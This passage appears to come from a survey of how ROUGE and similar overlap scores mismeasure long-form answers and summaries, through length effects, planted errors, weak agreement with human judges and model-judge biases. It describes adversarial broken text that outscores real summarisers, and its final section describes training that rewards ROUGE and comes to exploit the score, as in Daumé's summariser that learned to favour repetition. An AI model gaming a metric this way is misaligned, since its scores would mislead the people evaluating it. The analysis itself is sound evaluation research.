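Krishna and colleagues thought that length partly explained why their system had beaten others. Example answers from a public demonstration of a BART model averaged 59 words, against 187 for theirs. Cutting their answers to about 56 tokens lowered their score by 2.2 points, and their lead over the version of BART that looks up passages was 5.9 points, which suggests that length accounts for a bit more than a third of the lead. This estimate is rough because an answer that stops mid-sentence differs from one written to be short, and because the demonstration model wasn't the one on the leaderboard. On a dialogue task that calls for single sentences, their system scored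 below BART and RAG on ROUGE-L.

Length still affects comparisons of current systems. *STRUCTSURVEY* (2026) presents a program that writes survey papers and compares it with an earlier one, SurveyForge. The new program writes longer papers, with higher ROUGE-1 recall (0.448 against 0.419) and about the same precision. The researchers took the steady precision as a sign that the extra text was on topic. That may be right, but adding text that matches the reference at the same rate always raises F1, and function words make up much of any match.

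Across the papers, the correlation between extra length and gain in F1 was 0.674 for ROUGE-1 and 0.394 for ROUGE-2, so length explains part of the improvement, and more of it for single words than for word pairs.

Length matters less when the answers and references are all short. *RECOM* used 21 measures, and for the typical one, differences in length explained only about 3% of the variation in the gap between real and mismatched answers.

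Length still distorted one comparison between models. BERTScore precision seemed to separate the five models better than any other measure, with a largest gap of 0.63 (Cohen's *d*), but adjusting for length shrank that gap to 0.09.

### Wordy answers and short references

When the reference is short, extra words have the opposite effect. Once an answer has matched every word of the reference, each further word lowers F1 because it cannot make a new match. This happened to the twelve-word reply that contained the correct answer "1813".

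*Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) measures the effect on LoCoMo, a test of whether a model can recall details from long conversations. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the same conversations with three different instructions on how to answer. Its average word-level F1 was 18.7 with the first instruction, 36.1 with the second, and 52.9 with the third, which asked for terse answers. They attribute the whole 34-point difference to wordiness and grade with a model judge instead of F1. The instructions could also have changed how often the model was right, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

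The break-even rule explains why length can both help and hurt. Padding an explanation raises its score against a 130-word reference because many reference words are left to match, but padding a sentence lowers its score against a one-word reference because none are left.

Cut-offs make the penalty for wordy answers harsher. A 100-word answer that contains the whole reference answer can reach the usual cut-off of 0.3 only if the reference has at least 18 words, and the references in most short-answer datasets are much shorter. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Mistral's answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below 0.3, whether or not they were right. Its wrong answers also tended to be longer than its right ones, so a failing grade was correct for some of the long answers.

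The size of the penalty depends on how the model writes. On TriviaQA, as on Natural Questions, short sample answers raised Mistral's accuracy much more under ROUGE-L (from 29.0% to 53.8%) than under the model judge (from 64.8% to 69.7%).

Shi and colleagues chose ROUGE-L recall as their main overlap score because the models they tested, from the Qwen and Gemma families, usually answer in complete sentences, while the references are short phrases. Correct but wordy answers would score lower on precision and F1, so the researchers used those only as secondary measures.

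Recall doesn't penalise padding or hedging either, so they also use a model judge, which must find both that the answer means the same as the reference and that its final answer matches the reference's.

Model judges also have length biases. *Penalizing Length* (2025), a paper on the automatic evaluation of translations, reviews evidence that judges tend to prefer longer answers regardless of quality, and that judges looking for translation errors find fewer in longer texts. Length also affects scores based on whole claims. These scores rose with response length in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), and favoured short answers in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) until the researchers controlled for length.

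## Wrong answers and broken text that reuse the reference's words

A wrong answer can also score well without padding if it repeats the reference almost exactly and changes only the word that determines the meaning. The reversed ice answer scored 0.875 this way.

How much such an edit lowers the score depends mainly on the length of the text. Suppose a candidate copies a reference of *n* words but replaces one word in the middle, such as a number. One word in *n* no longer matches, so ROUGE-1 F1 falls by 1/*n*. Two bigrams contain that word, so ROUGE-2 F1 falls by 2/(*n* − 1). Inserting "not" lowers the score less. All the reference's words are still there, so ROUGE-1 recall stays at 1 and only precision drops. Swapping two nonadjacent names leaves ROUGE-1 unchanged but breaks four bigrams.

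The table gives the loss in points out of 100 for the 16-word ice reference and for an answer of 130 words, the average length in ELI5. These figures hold if the new words and pairs match nothing else in the reference.

| Edit | ROUGE-1, 16 words | ROUGE-2, 16 words | ROUGE-1, 130 words | ROUGE-2, 130 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace one word | 6.3 | 13.3 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Insert "not" | 3.0 | 9.7 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
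| Swap two names | 0 | 26.7 | 0 | 3.1 |

Omitting a harmless ten-word closing sentence from the 130-word answer would lower its ROUGE-1 score by four points, about ten times as much as adding a "not" that reverses the explanation.

### The police and the gunman

Lin illustrated this problem with "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police", which tie on ROUGE-2 against the reference "police killed the gunman". Lin's paper has two more candidates, and the last row below adds a fully grammatical reversal. Every sentence has four words, so recall, precision and F1 are equal. ROUGE-S, another score in Lin's package, counts pairs of words that occur in the same order in both texts, however far apart they are.

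| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | ROUGE-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| police kill the gunman | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| the gunman kill police | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| the gunman police killed | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| gunman the killed police | 1.00 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| the gunman killed police | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

ROUGE-1 gives full marks to the last three rows, though one is gibberish and another makes the gunman the killer. It gives a lower score to "police kill the gunman", which has the right meaning but the wrong tense. ROUGE-2 gives its highest score to "the gunman police killed", which is somewhat defensible because a reader could take the phrase to mean the gunman whom police killed. ROUGE-L and ROUGE-S both rank "police kill the gunman" first.

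The ROUGE-2 tie occurs only with stemming off. With stemming on, "kill" matches "killed", so the first candidate gets 1.00 on every score while the second stays at 0.33 on ROUGE-2. Stemming doesn't help with the last row, where every word already matches. Word order affects ROUGE-2 this much only because the sentences are so short. In a 130-word answer, the same exchange of roles would lower ROUGE-2 by about three points.

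### Planted errors in real documents

Researchers measure how much a serious error lowers a score by planting one in a real document and scoring the result against the original. In *Objectify, Don't Delete*, Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026) planted eleven kinds of defect, one at a time, in 40 reference notes from a public collection of doctor–patient conversations. An unaltered note would score 1, and the table shows how far ROUGE-1 fell below that.

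| Change to the note | Drop in ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|
| Sentence from the treatment plan moved into the patient's history | 0.000 |
| Patient's sex changed | 0.004 |
| Qualifying phrase deleted | 0.007 |
| Normal examination finding invented | 0.016 |
| Patient's main complaint rewritten as a narrative | 0.030 |
| 15% of words deleted at random | 0.081 |

ROUGE-1 was measuring how much of the text had changed, so the largest drop among the eleven defects came from the wordy complaint, which is mostly a fault of style. That drop was about seven times as large as the one for getting the patient's sex wrong. The drop for random deletion follows from the formula. With 15% of the words gone, recall is 0.85 and precision is 1, so F1 is 0.919, which is 0.081 below full marks.

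BERTScore did no better when the patient's sex was wrong, falling by only 0.001. Model judges that each looked for one specific kind of defect found a median of 95% of the planted defects. A judge that checked broadly for content in the wrong section found every misplaced sentence, but it also flagged 70% of the unaltered notes.

Changing a single symbol in a logical formula can change its meaning but barely lower its ROUGE score. *Assessing the Sensitivity and Alignment of FOL Closeness Metrics (2025)* altered formulas that translate English sentences into logic and scored them against the originals. ROUGE was still 0.93 after changes to negation and 0.96 after changes that confused "and" with "or". BLEU fell to 0.68 after the negation changes, but only to 0.88 after the "and"/"or" changes. A score that compares the formulas as graphs fell to 0.38 after the negation changes.

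All these experiments introduce small errors into the reference. A model answers questions without access to the reference, so its wrong answers rarely differ from it by only one word. The planted errors show how high a wrong answer can score, and typical wrong answers will score lower. But a wrong answer can outscore a right one without matching the reference that closely, as the medical answer with the wrong gene did.

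### Text that means nothing

A program can score well without writing sentences if it uses words the reference is likely to contain. *Older versions of the ROUGEeval summarization evaluation system were easier to fool* (Sjöbergh, 2007, *Information Processing and Management*) showed this with a simple program that chained together frequent word pairs from the documents it was supposed to summarise. The results got high ROUGE scores, although human readers would not consider them good summaries.

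F1 takes precision into account, and precision falls with every word that matches nothing. This protects against such text unless the program that writes it chooses its words carefully. Mu and Lim (2022), in *Universal Evasion Attacks on Summarization Scoring*, trained a model on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail to predict which words of an article would appear in the human summary. About three quarters of the words in these summaries also occur in the article. A simple program then copied the longest runs of predicted words from the article, one after another, and stopped when the remaining runs were too short. Part of one output reads "three in the. the Ashes and he s."

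The table compares two versions of this program with three of the six real summarisation systems in the study. SimCLS was the best of the six on all three scores. Each score is an F1 out of 100.

| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNBERT | 42.69 | 19.60 | 38.85 |
| BART | 44.16 | 21.28 | 40.90 |
| SimCLS | 46.67 | 22.15 | 43.54 |
| Broken text, runs of three words or more | 46.71 | 20.39 | 43.56 |
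| Broken text, runs of two words or more | 48.18 | 19.84 | 45.35 |

The broken text beat every real system on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L. Counting precision didn't prevent this, because the program output few words that were unlikely to match the reference. ROUGE-2 ranked both versions below the three strongest systems but above PNBERT and two older ones.

In the last two rows, requiring longer runs raises ROUGE-2 by half a point and lowers ROUGE-1 by a point and a half. Someone trying to cheat only on longer n-grams would copy longer and longer stretches of the article until the output consisted of whole sentences. That text would at least be readable, but the score still wouldn't reflect whether the sentences were the right ones or whether the program had put a false word into one of them.

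Longer n-grams are most useful against scrambled word order, which ROUGE-1 ignores by design. *A Comparative Study of Evaluation Metrics for Long-Document Financial Narrative Summarization (2026)* corrupted summaries in three ways and counted how often each score rated the original above its corrupted copy. When the words were shuffled, ROUGE-1 never rated the original higher, because the two versions always tied. ROUGE-2 was best at detecting shuffled words, and ROUGE-3, which counts runs of three words, was best at detecting deleted words.

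Mu and Lim suggested checking a text's grammar before scoring it. On 100 articles, the broken text scored 2.64 on a measure based on a grammar-correction program (higher is worse), while the real systems scored between 1.59 and 2.17. On a second measure, which compares grammatical relations in the candidate and the reference, the broken text scored better than two of the real systems. Neither measure would detect a fluent false statement.

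Scores that compare meaning can also reward broken text. Mu and Lim found that a single full stop gets an average BERTScore of about 89 out of 100, slightly more than SimCLS's summaries got. ROUGE gives the full stop zero.

A summariser can guess the reference's words more easily because it has the article to draw on. A system that answers "Why does ice float?" from memory has only the question, so the trick should work less well there. Even so, copying an ELI5 question five times was enough to beat two serious systems. Training that rewards overlap can also lead models to produce such text without anyone intending it.

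### Correct answers in other words

The same word matching that gives wrong answers credit can also score correct answers too low, as it did with the paraphrase about ice.

Rewording a text lowers its word overlap with the original, and researchers sometimes rely on this. *SAUL (2026)*, a paper on making language models forget specific information, used reworded questions to test whether a model had forgotten something or only stopped responding to familiar phrasing. The 1,017 rewordings had an average ROUGE-L F1 of 0.499 against the original questions, and the researchers took this low overlap as a sign of good paraphrases. A reworded question has to keep the names it asks about, which limits how much it can change. Two paragraph-long explanations can differ more, so they would probably overlap less.

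Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReEvalMed*, measured both errors on the same material. They had a language model rewrite chest X-ray reports, changing one aspect at a time, either in a way that would matter to a patient's treatment or in a way that would not. Clinicians checked all 400 pairs. These are the average ROUGE-L scores out of 100:

| Aspect changed | Serious error | Harmless change |
|---|---|---|
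| Negation | 88.67 | 46.60 |
| Size or distance | 95.84 | 71.47 |
| Degree of certainty | 88.18 | 67.98 |
| All aspects | 87.90 | 65.95 |

With averages like these, any pass mark between 66 and 87 would pass the typical dangerous report and fail the typical correct one.

The design of the study accounts for part of the gap. In the pairs with serious errors, the researchers kept much of the surrounding report, which matches perfectly because it is identical in both versions. In the harmless pairs, they often kept only the altered passage. When two of their printed examples are scored without any surrounding text, the serious error scores lower than the harmless change, as it should. Changing "No evidence of pneumothorax" to "Pneumothorax is present" gives a ROUGE-L F1 of 0.29, and changing "No pleural effusion is seen" to "There is no definite pleural effusion" gives 0.55. In their examples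 for size, the serious error still scores higher. Changing a mass from 3 cm to 8 cm gives 0.88, and changing a tube's distance from 1 cm to 0.9 cm gives 0.82.

Real reports contain a lot of text besides the sentence that matters, so the version with surrounding text is closer to practice for the serious errors. For a fair comparison, the harmless changes needed surrounding text too.

Matching synonyms didn't fix the problem. METEOR, an overlap score that also accepts synonyms and different forms of a word, averaged 89.40 on the serious errors and 70.20 on the harmless changes. Only two of the study's nine measures gave the harmless changes higher scores, and by less than three points. One was GREEN, a language model trained to find errors in radiology reports.

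Palau, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluency*, ran a similar test on reports of spine scans, using BLEU and BERTScore. Paraphrasing a report lowered its BERTScore by 6.6%, as did reversing its negations, while naming the wrong vertebrae lowered it by 5.3%. Paraphrasing lowered BLEU by 14.2%. However, one of the synonyms they treated as harmless was "disc protrusion" for "disc bulge". Radiologists usually class a protrusion as a kind of herniation, and the same study treats confusing a bulge with a herniation as an error. Some of the penalty for paraphrasing may therefore have been deserved.

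Overlap with a human report can be very low even when a system is not simply wrong. Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification*, had seven models write reports on chest X-rays. Against the radiologists' reports, the models' average ROUGE-L ranged from 0.04 to 0.17, and no model's BLEU was above 0.03. They illustrate the cause with "blunted costophrenic angle" and "trace pleural effusion", which both point to a little fluid at the base of the lung but have no word in common. An answer that used one where the reference used the other would get no credit for that phrase.

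The two phrases are not quite interchangeable, because the first describes what is visible on the image and the second is the diagnosis. The study's rules treat them as separate steps. The models also made real mistakes, and the experiment didn't measure how much of the low score came from mistakes and how much from wording. But ROUGE-L was a poor guide to whether a report's conclusions followed from its findings, which was the quality the researchers cared about. Although Lingshu-7B had the highest ROUGE-L of the seven models, at 0.17 against 0.13 for MedGemma-27B, 98% of MedGemma's conclusions followed from its findings, compared with 96% of Lingshu's. MedGemma also left out fewer of the conclusions that its findings required.

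A correct answer worded much like the reference can still lose points if the reference is wrong. Clinicians reviewed the 40 notes that Gupta and colleagues used and confirmed that 32 contained at least one statement the conversation didn't support. One reference note describes an examination of the left wrist for a patient who came in with pain in the right arm. A system that wrote "right" instead of "left" would lose a matching word and two matching word pairs.

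## How well overlap scores agree with human judges

To find out whether a metric measures quality, researchers have people grade some of the texts it scored and check how closely the scores agree with the grades. They can measure agreement in several ways, and a metric that does well on one measure can do poorly on another.

The traditional check compares whole systems. Researchers average a system's scores over all its texts, average the human ratings of those texts, and do the same for every other system. The *system-level correlation* measures how well the two lists of averages match. If *x* is the metric's score and *z* the human rating for system *i* on text *j*, with *N* systems and *M* texts, it is

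$$r_{\text{sys}} = \text{corr}\left(\left\{\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} x_{ij},\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} z_{ij}\right)\right\}_{i=1}^{N}\right)$$

A stricter check correlates scores with ratings for individual texts, without averaging them first. Researchers can also show people two answers to the same question and count how often the metric gives the higher score to the answer they preferred, which would happen half the time by chance.

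Papers use different correlation coefficients. Pearson's measures how close the points lie to a straight line when the metric's scores are plotted against the judges' scores, and Spearman's does the same with ranks. Kendall's tau compares how the metric and the judges order each pair of answers. If they put *P* pairs in the same order and *Q* pairs in opposite orders, with no ties, tau is (*P* − *Q*)/(*P* + *Q*), so a tau of 0.5 means that they agree on 75% of pairs.

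### Why averages agree better than single answers

An answer's ROUGE score depends partly on luck, such as whether its writer chose "water" or "liquid". Over many answers the luck evens out. Suppose each answer's score is its system's true quality plus a random error. If the systems' true quality has a standard deviation of *s* and the errors have a standard deviation of σ, the correlation between true quality and the average score over *M* answers is

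$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + \sigma^2/M}}$$

The table takes σ to be 10 points on a 100-point scale.

| Answers averaged | Systems differ widely (*s* = 2 points) | Systems are close (*s* = 0.5 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.85 |

The same metric can therefore have a correlation of 0.99 with quality across systems and still tell a reader almost nothing about one answer.

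Averaging removes only random errors. If a system always writes longer answers or uses stock phrases that the references share, its average score is off by the same amount no matter how many answers are averaged. Adding a fixed error for each system, with a standard deviation of one point across systems, limits the correlation to 0.89 for the widely differing systems and 0.45 for the close ones, even with unlimited answers.

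### Lin's correlations

In 2004, Lin tested ROUGE at the system level, using the conference judges' coverage scores as the human ratings. The correlations here are Pearson correlations, with one reference per summary.

| Task | Systems | Summaries judged per system | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-1 without function words | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One article, 100 words, 2001 | 12 | 149 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
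| One article, 100 words, 2002 | 14 | 295 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| One article, 10 words, 2003 | 14 | 624 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Several articles, 100 words, 2001 | 14 | 29 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Several articles, 100 words, 2002 | 10 | 59 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Several articles, 100 words, 2003 | 18 | 30 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

The correlations for 100-word summaries of single articles were good evidence for ROUGE-2. Lin suggested that the multi-article results were weaker because the judges had read only about 30 summaries per system, which fits the formula above. With 14 systems, a correlation must exceed 0.53 to differ significantly from zero at the usual 95% level, so the 0.48 for ROUGE-1 in 2001 is compatible with no relationship.

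The correlation also depended on summary length. In 2001, the judges read 29 summaries per system at each of several lengths. With three references, the correlation for ROUGE-2 was 0.43 at 50 words, 0.84 at 200 and 0.88 at 400. A longer summary has more words to count, so luck probably affects its score less. That is encouraging for long-form answers, but the summarisers all worked from the same articles, unlike people who answer a question on Reddit.

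The systems also differed a lot in quality, and each group included one or two simple baselines. A metric can get a high correlation by separating the good systems from the bad ones, even if it can't rank the good ones.

### Systems with similar scores

In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) tested ROUGE on the comparisons that researchers usually make. They surveyed recent papers and found that new summarisation systems beat earlier ones by an average of 0.5 points on ROUGE-1. They then used two collections of human ratings for news summaries, SummEval (16 systems) and REALSumm (25 systems), each with 100 rated summaries per system.

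Across all pairs of systems, ROUGE-1 had a Kendall's tau with human judgments of 0.45 on SummEval and 0.73 on REALSumm. For pairs whose ROUGE-1 scores were within 0.5 points of each other, about the size of a typical published improvement, tau was 0.08 and 0.0. ROUGE-1 and the human judges agreed on which of these systems was better about as often as expected by chance.

BERTScore had a similar problem. On SummEval, its tau was 0.77 over all pairs and 0.42 over the closest fifth.

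These figures are uncertain. The closest fifth of SummEval's pairs is only 24 pairs, so a tau of 0.08 means about 13 were in the right order and 11 in the wrong one. Even the standard correlations were imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.84 for ROUGE-2 on SummEval. Deutsch and colleagues computed each system's ROUGE score over all 11,490 test articles instead of the 100 with human ratings, which cut the average width of the intervals by 51% on SummEval and 16% on REALSumm. The human rankings were still unstable, since those from two random samples of 100 articles would agree with a tau of only 0.80 to 0.85.

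ROUGE usually orders two systems correctly when their scores are 5 to 10 points apart. Two decades of small gains therefore probably add up to a real improvement, even if some of the individual gains were not real improvements.

Overlap scores may become less useful as systems improve, because differing from the reference is not a fault if the reference is no better than the candidate. In *References Matter*, three master's students rated summaries of 48 documents from 12 genres, including four models' summaries and five written by people. They rated Claude 3.5's summaries at least as high as the human ones on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Automatic scores correlated weakly or not at all with the ratings, although the correlation tended to rise with more references.

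### Choosing between two answers

Evidence about summaries may not carry over to long-form answers. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues hired experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history, through a freelancing site. The experts compared pairs of answers to questions from two Reddit forums and explained their choices, spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question. They made 260 judgments on 140 pairs. Each pair had one human answer and either a second human answer or one from an early GPT-3 model.

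The researchers added preferences from earlier work on WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searches the web before it answers, and from the earlier work by Krishna and colleagues in which volunteers preferred human answers. The table shows how often each rule picked the answer that people preferred.

| Comparison | Pairs | Higher ROUGE | Longer answer | Another person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' choices | 129 | 58% | 68% | 80% |
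| WebGPT, person against model | 637 | 53% | 52% | 73% |
| WebGPT, two model answers | 1,923 | 53% | 57% | 73% |
| Krishna and colleagues, person against model | 419 | 43% | 61% | not measured |
| Krishna and colleagues, two model answers | 370 | 52% | 48% | not measured |

ROUGE's best result was 58% agreement with the experts' choices. Only 109 of those pairs had a reference answer, and random guessing would do that well about 6% of the time. Picking the longer answer did better. BERTScore reached 57%, and the best of the other metrics, a GPT-3 model trained on human preferences, reached 69%.

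Xu and colleagues also checked whether ROUGE tracks any particular quality of an answer, and found no sign that it does. The answer with the higher ROUGE score was more factual in 40% to 51% of comparisons and more coherent in 46% to 54%.

The experts' explanations help show why. Factual accuracy was the most common topic, appearing in 36 of 50 sampled explanations. WebGPT's crowdworkers mentioned it in only 20 of 50 and paid more attention to conciseness and specific detail. Both groups most often based their decision on how easy the answer was to follow. Word overlap doesn't directly measure any of these qualities.

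### A harder test with better references

The references in that study were other Reddit answers, which might explain ROUGE's poor results. For *LFQA-E*, Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026) had two experts check that each reference covered the points needed to answer the question, and discarded it if either objected. The benchmark has 1,618 questions and 7,323 pairs of answers in 15 subjects. The English questions come from recent posts on "Explain Like I'm Five", and the Chinese ones from practice papers for university entrance exams and from postgraduate entrance exams.

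The pairs were deliberately hard to judge. Paired human answers had similar vote counts or exam marks, and paired model answers came from two models of comparable ability. Annotators listed the key information in the reference, looked for it in both answers, and chose the better answer or declared a tie. This procedure should suit an overlap score, which also compares each answer with the reference.

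| Grader | English | Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer | 42.8% | 52.6% | 47.7% |
| ROUGE-1 | 55.5% | 49.7% | 52.6% |
| BERTScore | 54.1% | 52.4% | 53.3% |
| GPT-4o | 61.7% | 53.2% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5 | 64.8% | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| New human annotators | 83.3% | 76.5% | 79.9% |

ROUGE-1 still agreed poorly with human judges when given better references. Some of the disagreement came from ties, because ROUGE-1 rarely gives two answers exactly the same score. Excluding ties, it picked the better answer 57.5% of the time in English and 53.8% in Chinese, compared with 50% for random guessing.

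Like earlier researchers, Fan, Ling and colleagues blame ROUGE's disagreements with human judges on shared topic words and padding. Because they chose pairs of answers of nearly equal quality, their benchmark gives little evidence of how well ROUGE would distinguish a good answer from a poor one.

### Kinds of question

ROUGE-L works much better on some questions than on others. In *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025) collected 5,236 answers from seven language models and had people rate 2,079 of them for correctness and informativeness. The questions were ambiguous ones from ASQA, open-ended ones from Yahoo! Answers (the ANTIQUE dataset) and factual ones based on 50 Wikipedia pages (WikiEval).

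The table gives Spearman correlations, calculated answer by answer, between human ratings and scores from ROUGE-L, BERTScore and a GPT-4o judge. The judge had either brief or detailed instructions.

| Grader | ASQA | ANTIQUE | WikiEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.11 | −0.08 | 0.56 |
| BERTScore | 0.16 | −0.24 | 0.56 |
| Model judge, brief instructions | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Model judge, detailed instructions | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.49 |

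On WikiEval, ROUGE-L did slightly better than the judge, but on ANTIQUE it was useless. Xian and colleagues attribute the difference to the questions. A question about a fact on a Wikipedia page has one right answer with predictable names and terms, while a request for advice or an opinion has many good answers that share few words.

The published figures are labelled as averages over the seven models, but they aren't plain averages. On ANTIQUE, the seven models' ROUGE-L correlations average about +0.06, while the published figure is −0.08. The researchers probably pooled all the answers to compute it. If so, ROUGE-L was weakly related to quality among answers by the same model, and the correlation turned negative when the models were combined because some better models wrote less like the references.

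The results also varied by model. On ASQA, ROUGE-L's correlation with the ratings was 0.53 for Mistral-7B's answers and −0.02 for Llama3-8B's. A researcher who validated the metric on one model could reach the wrong conclusion about another.

ASQA's separate count of short facts had a correlation of 0.41 with human ratings, much higher than ROUGE-L's and close to the briefly instructed judge's 0.42.

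ROUGE-L scores fell as these models' answers grew longer, but on ELI5 they rose with length. The break-even rule can explain both results if many of these models' answers were longer than their references. Answers with rarer words also got systematically different ROUGE-L scores, while human ratings on ANTIQUE and WikiEval were not clearly linked to word rarity. A model's typical answer length and vocabulary can therefore change its score without changing how people rate its answers.

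Xian and colleagues also sorted ANTIQUE's questions into six types. The largest group, at 31%, asked for reasons, and the next largest, at 26%, asked for instructions. Questions that needed evidence or personal experience were the hardest for every grader, including the model judges.

### Judges disagree too

No metric can agree with every human judge when the judges disagree with each other. In the expert study, Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two judges, ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. On LFQA-E, the two annotators' kappa was about 0.65. Xu and colleagues argue that experts disagree because they weigh qualities such as completeness and conciseness differently, not because some of them are wrong.

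People agree more when they have a narrower task. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) had three experts compare each of 1,994 answers with a reference and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. Their weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.79.

Model judges come closer than ROUGE to that human ceiling but still fall well short of it. On LFQA-E, GPT-5 closed about a third of the gap between ROUGE-1 and the new human annotators. Fan, Ling and colleagues also ran six model judges on the 2023 expert pairs. The judges matched the experts' choices 66% to 74% of the time, so some did about as well as always picking the longer answer, which had scored 68%.

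Model judges also have biases. Xian and colleagues found that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 each favoured its own answers, although the overall ranking of models was the same whichever one judged. On ANTIQUE, model judges' scores rose with answer length more than human ratings did. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) collected 1.3 million human preferences between long answers and found that model judges were sensitive to answer order and wordiness. A simple linear model based on nine rubric criteria did about as well as the judges. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that model judges' preferences differ substantially from people's, and that superficial features such as a citation's year sometimes affect them.

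Language models used as judges can also fail in ways a word count can't. On the English part of LFQA-E, DeepSeek-R1 matched the annotators on 59.6% of pairs at the researchers' usual temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. At temperature zero, it matched them on only 2.7%, so far below chance that it had probably stopped producing usable verdicts.

### When overlap tracks quality

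Matching words may be a good test for patent summaries. *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic metrics with human ratings on seven collections of summaries, including a new set of 180 summaries of 30 patents. Three engineering and computer science students rated the patent summaries. The table gives Kendall's tau for ROUGE and for the majority vote of three small open models acting as judges.

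| Summaries and quality rated | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Vote of three model judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, many systems: accuracy | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| News, many systems: coherence | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| News from CNN and the Daily Mail, one system: accuracy | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| News from the XSum dataset, one system: accuracy | −0.08 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.62 |
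| Government reports: coverage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Patents: accuracy | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Patents: coverage | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.95 |

Nguyen and colleagues explain the patent result by noting that replacing a term with a synonym can change what a patent claims, so a good summary keeps the original terms. One system turned "RIBS", an abbreviation for a method of synchronising radio signals, into "bribs", which is wrong and also leaves one fewer matching word.

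The evidence is thin, though. The study describes six summarisation systems, but its coefficients match what five would produce. With five, a tau of 0.80 means that nine of the ten pairs of systems were in the right order, and chance alone would give a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about 8% of the time. The study also aimed to grade summaries without human references, so ROUGE probably measured overlap with the patent itself. That rewards copying, and the researchers note that three systems that copied long passages got high ROUGE scores but low ratings for clarity.

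The government reports are also an exception, but of a different kind, because ROUGE-2 had a tau of 0.55 with coverage there while the judges' vote had no correlation with it. The researchers attribute this to the length of the documents, about 27,000 words by their count. They may have counted characters instead of words, since they also give the average length of the news summaries as 343 words, several times what is usual for that dataset. The judges had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and larger ones might also have done better.

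The two rows with only one system compare single summaries, since there are no other systems to average. ROUGE-1 had a tau of 0.23 in one row and −0.08 in the other, well below the 0.47 it reached on news with many systems. Even in that news comparison, its correlation with coherence was zero.

Overlap scores are most trustworthy when the systems' average scores differ by several points, each average covers hundreds of texts, and a good answer has to use particular words. The answers should also be similar in length and style, and the scores should be used to judge how much of the reference's content the answers cover, not whether they are true or easy to follow. Factual questions about a known document can come close to meeting these conditions. Comparisons of two strong models on open-ended questions usually don't, and grading a single answer can't, because there is nothing to average.

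## Training models to raise overlap scores

ROUGE's faults do limited harm when researchers only use it to compare finished answers. Copying the question five times can raise an answer's score, for example, but ordinary systems don't do this, so it rarely affects reported results. The faults matter more when researchers train a model to raise its ROUGE score. Training makes many small changes to the model and keeps those that raise the score, including changes that don't improve the answers, so enough training is likely to produce a model that exploits these faults.

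Hal Daumé, who studies language technology, described an early case on his blog nlpers in April 2008. His summariser for the 2006 Document Understanding Conference picked sentences from the source documents. One setting was meant to lower a sentence's rating if it resembled one already in the summary. When he had a program tune this setting for the highest ROUGE score, its value always came out negative, so the summariser favoured repetition.

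Daumé blamed the ROUGE software of the time for pooling several references. A 100-word summary could score well by including one important sentence and another that said nearly the same thing, because the repeat would match the equivalent sentence in another reference. With only one reference, the repeat would have added almost nothing to the score because matches were capped.

A reader replied that his team had seen the same thing in 2007. They tuned their summariser to pick whichever sentence added most to the ROUGE score. It ranked in the top ten on all three versions of ROUGE that the conference used, but 27th of 30 when judges rated the summaries for non-redundancy. Another reader pointed out that this rating covered clumsy wording, such as a full name where a pronoun would do, and not repeated content. The 27th place therefore only partly supports Daumé's explanation.

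### Turning a score into a reward

Daumé's program adjusted about a dozen numbers. A neural network has millions or billions, and it normally learns to write by predicting a reference text one word at a time. For example, given the question and the first nine words of the reference answer, it assigns a probability to every possible tenth word, and training raises the probability of the actual tenth word.

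ROUGE doesn't fit into this procedure because it is a count. A tiny change in the model's probabilities usually leaves the text, and therefore the count, exactly as it was, so the training program can't tell which direction is better. Reinforcement learning avoids the problem by treating the score as a reward:

1. The model writes an answer, drawing each word at random according to its probabilities.
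2. A program computes the answer's ROUGE score against the reference.
3. The program compares this score with a baseline, such as the score of the answer that the model writes when it takes the most probable word every time.
4. If the sampled answer beat the baseline, training raises the probability of every word in it. If the answer fell short, training lowers them.

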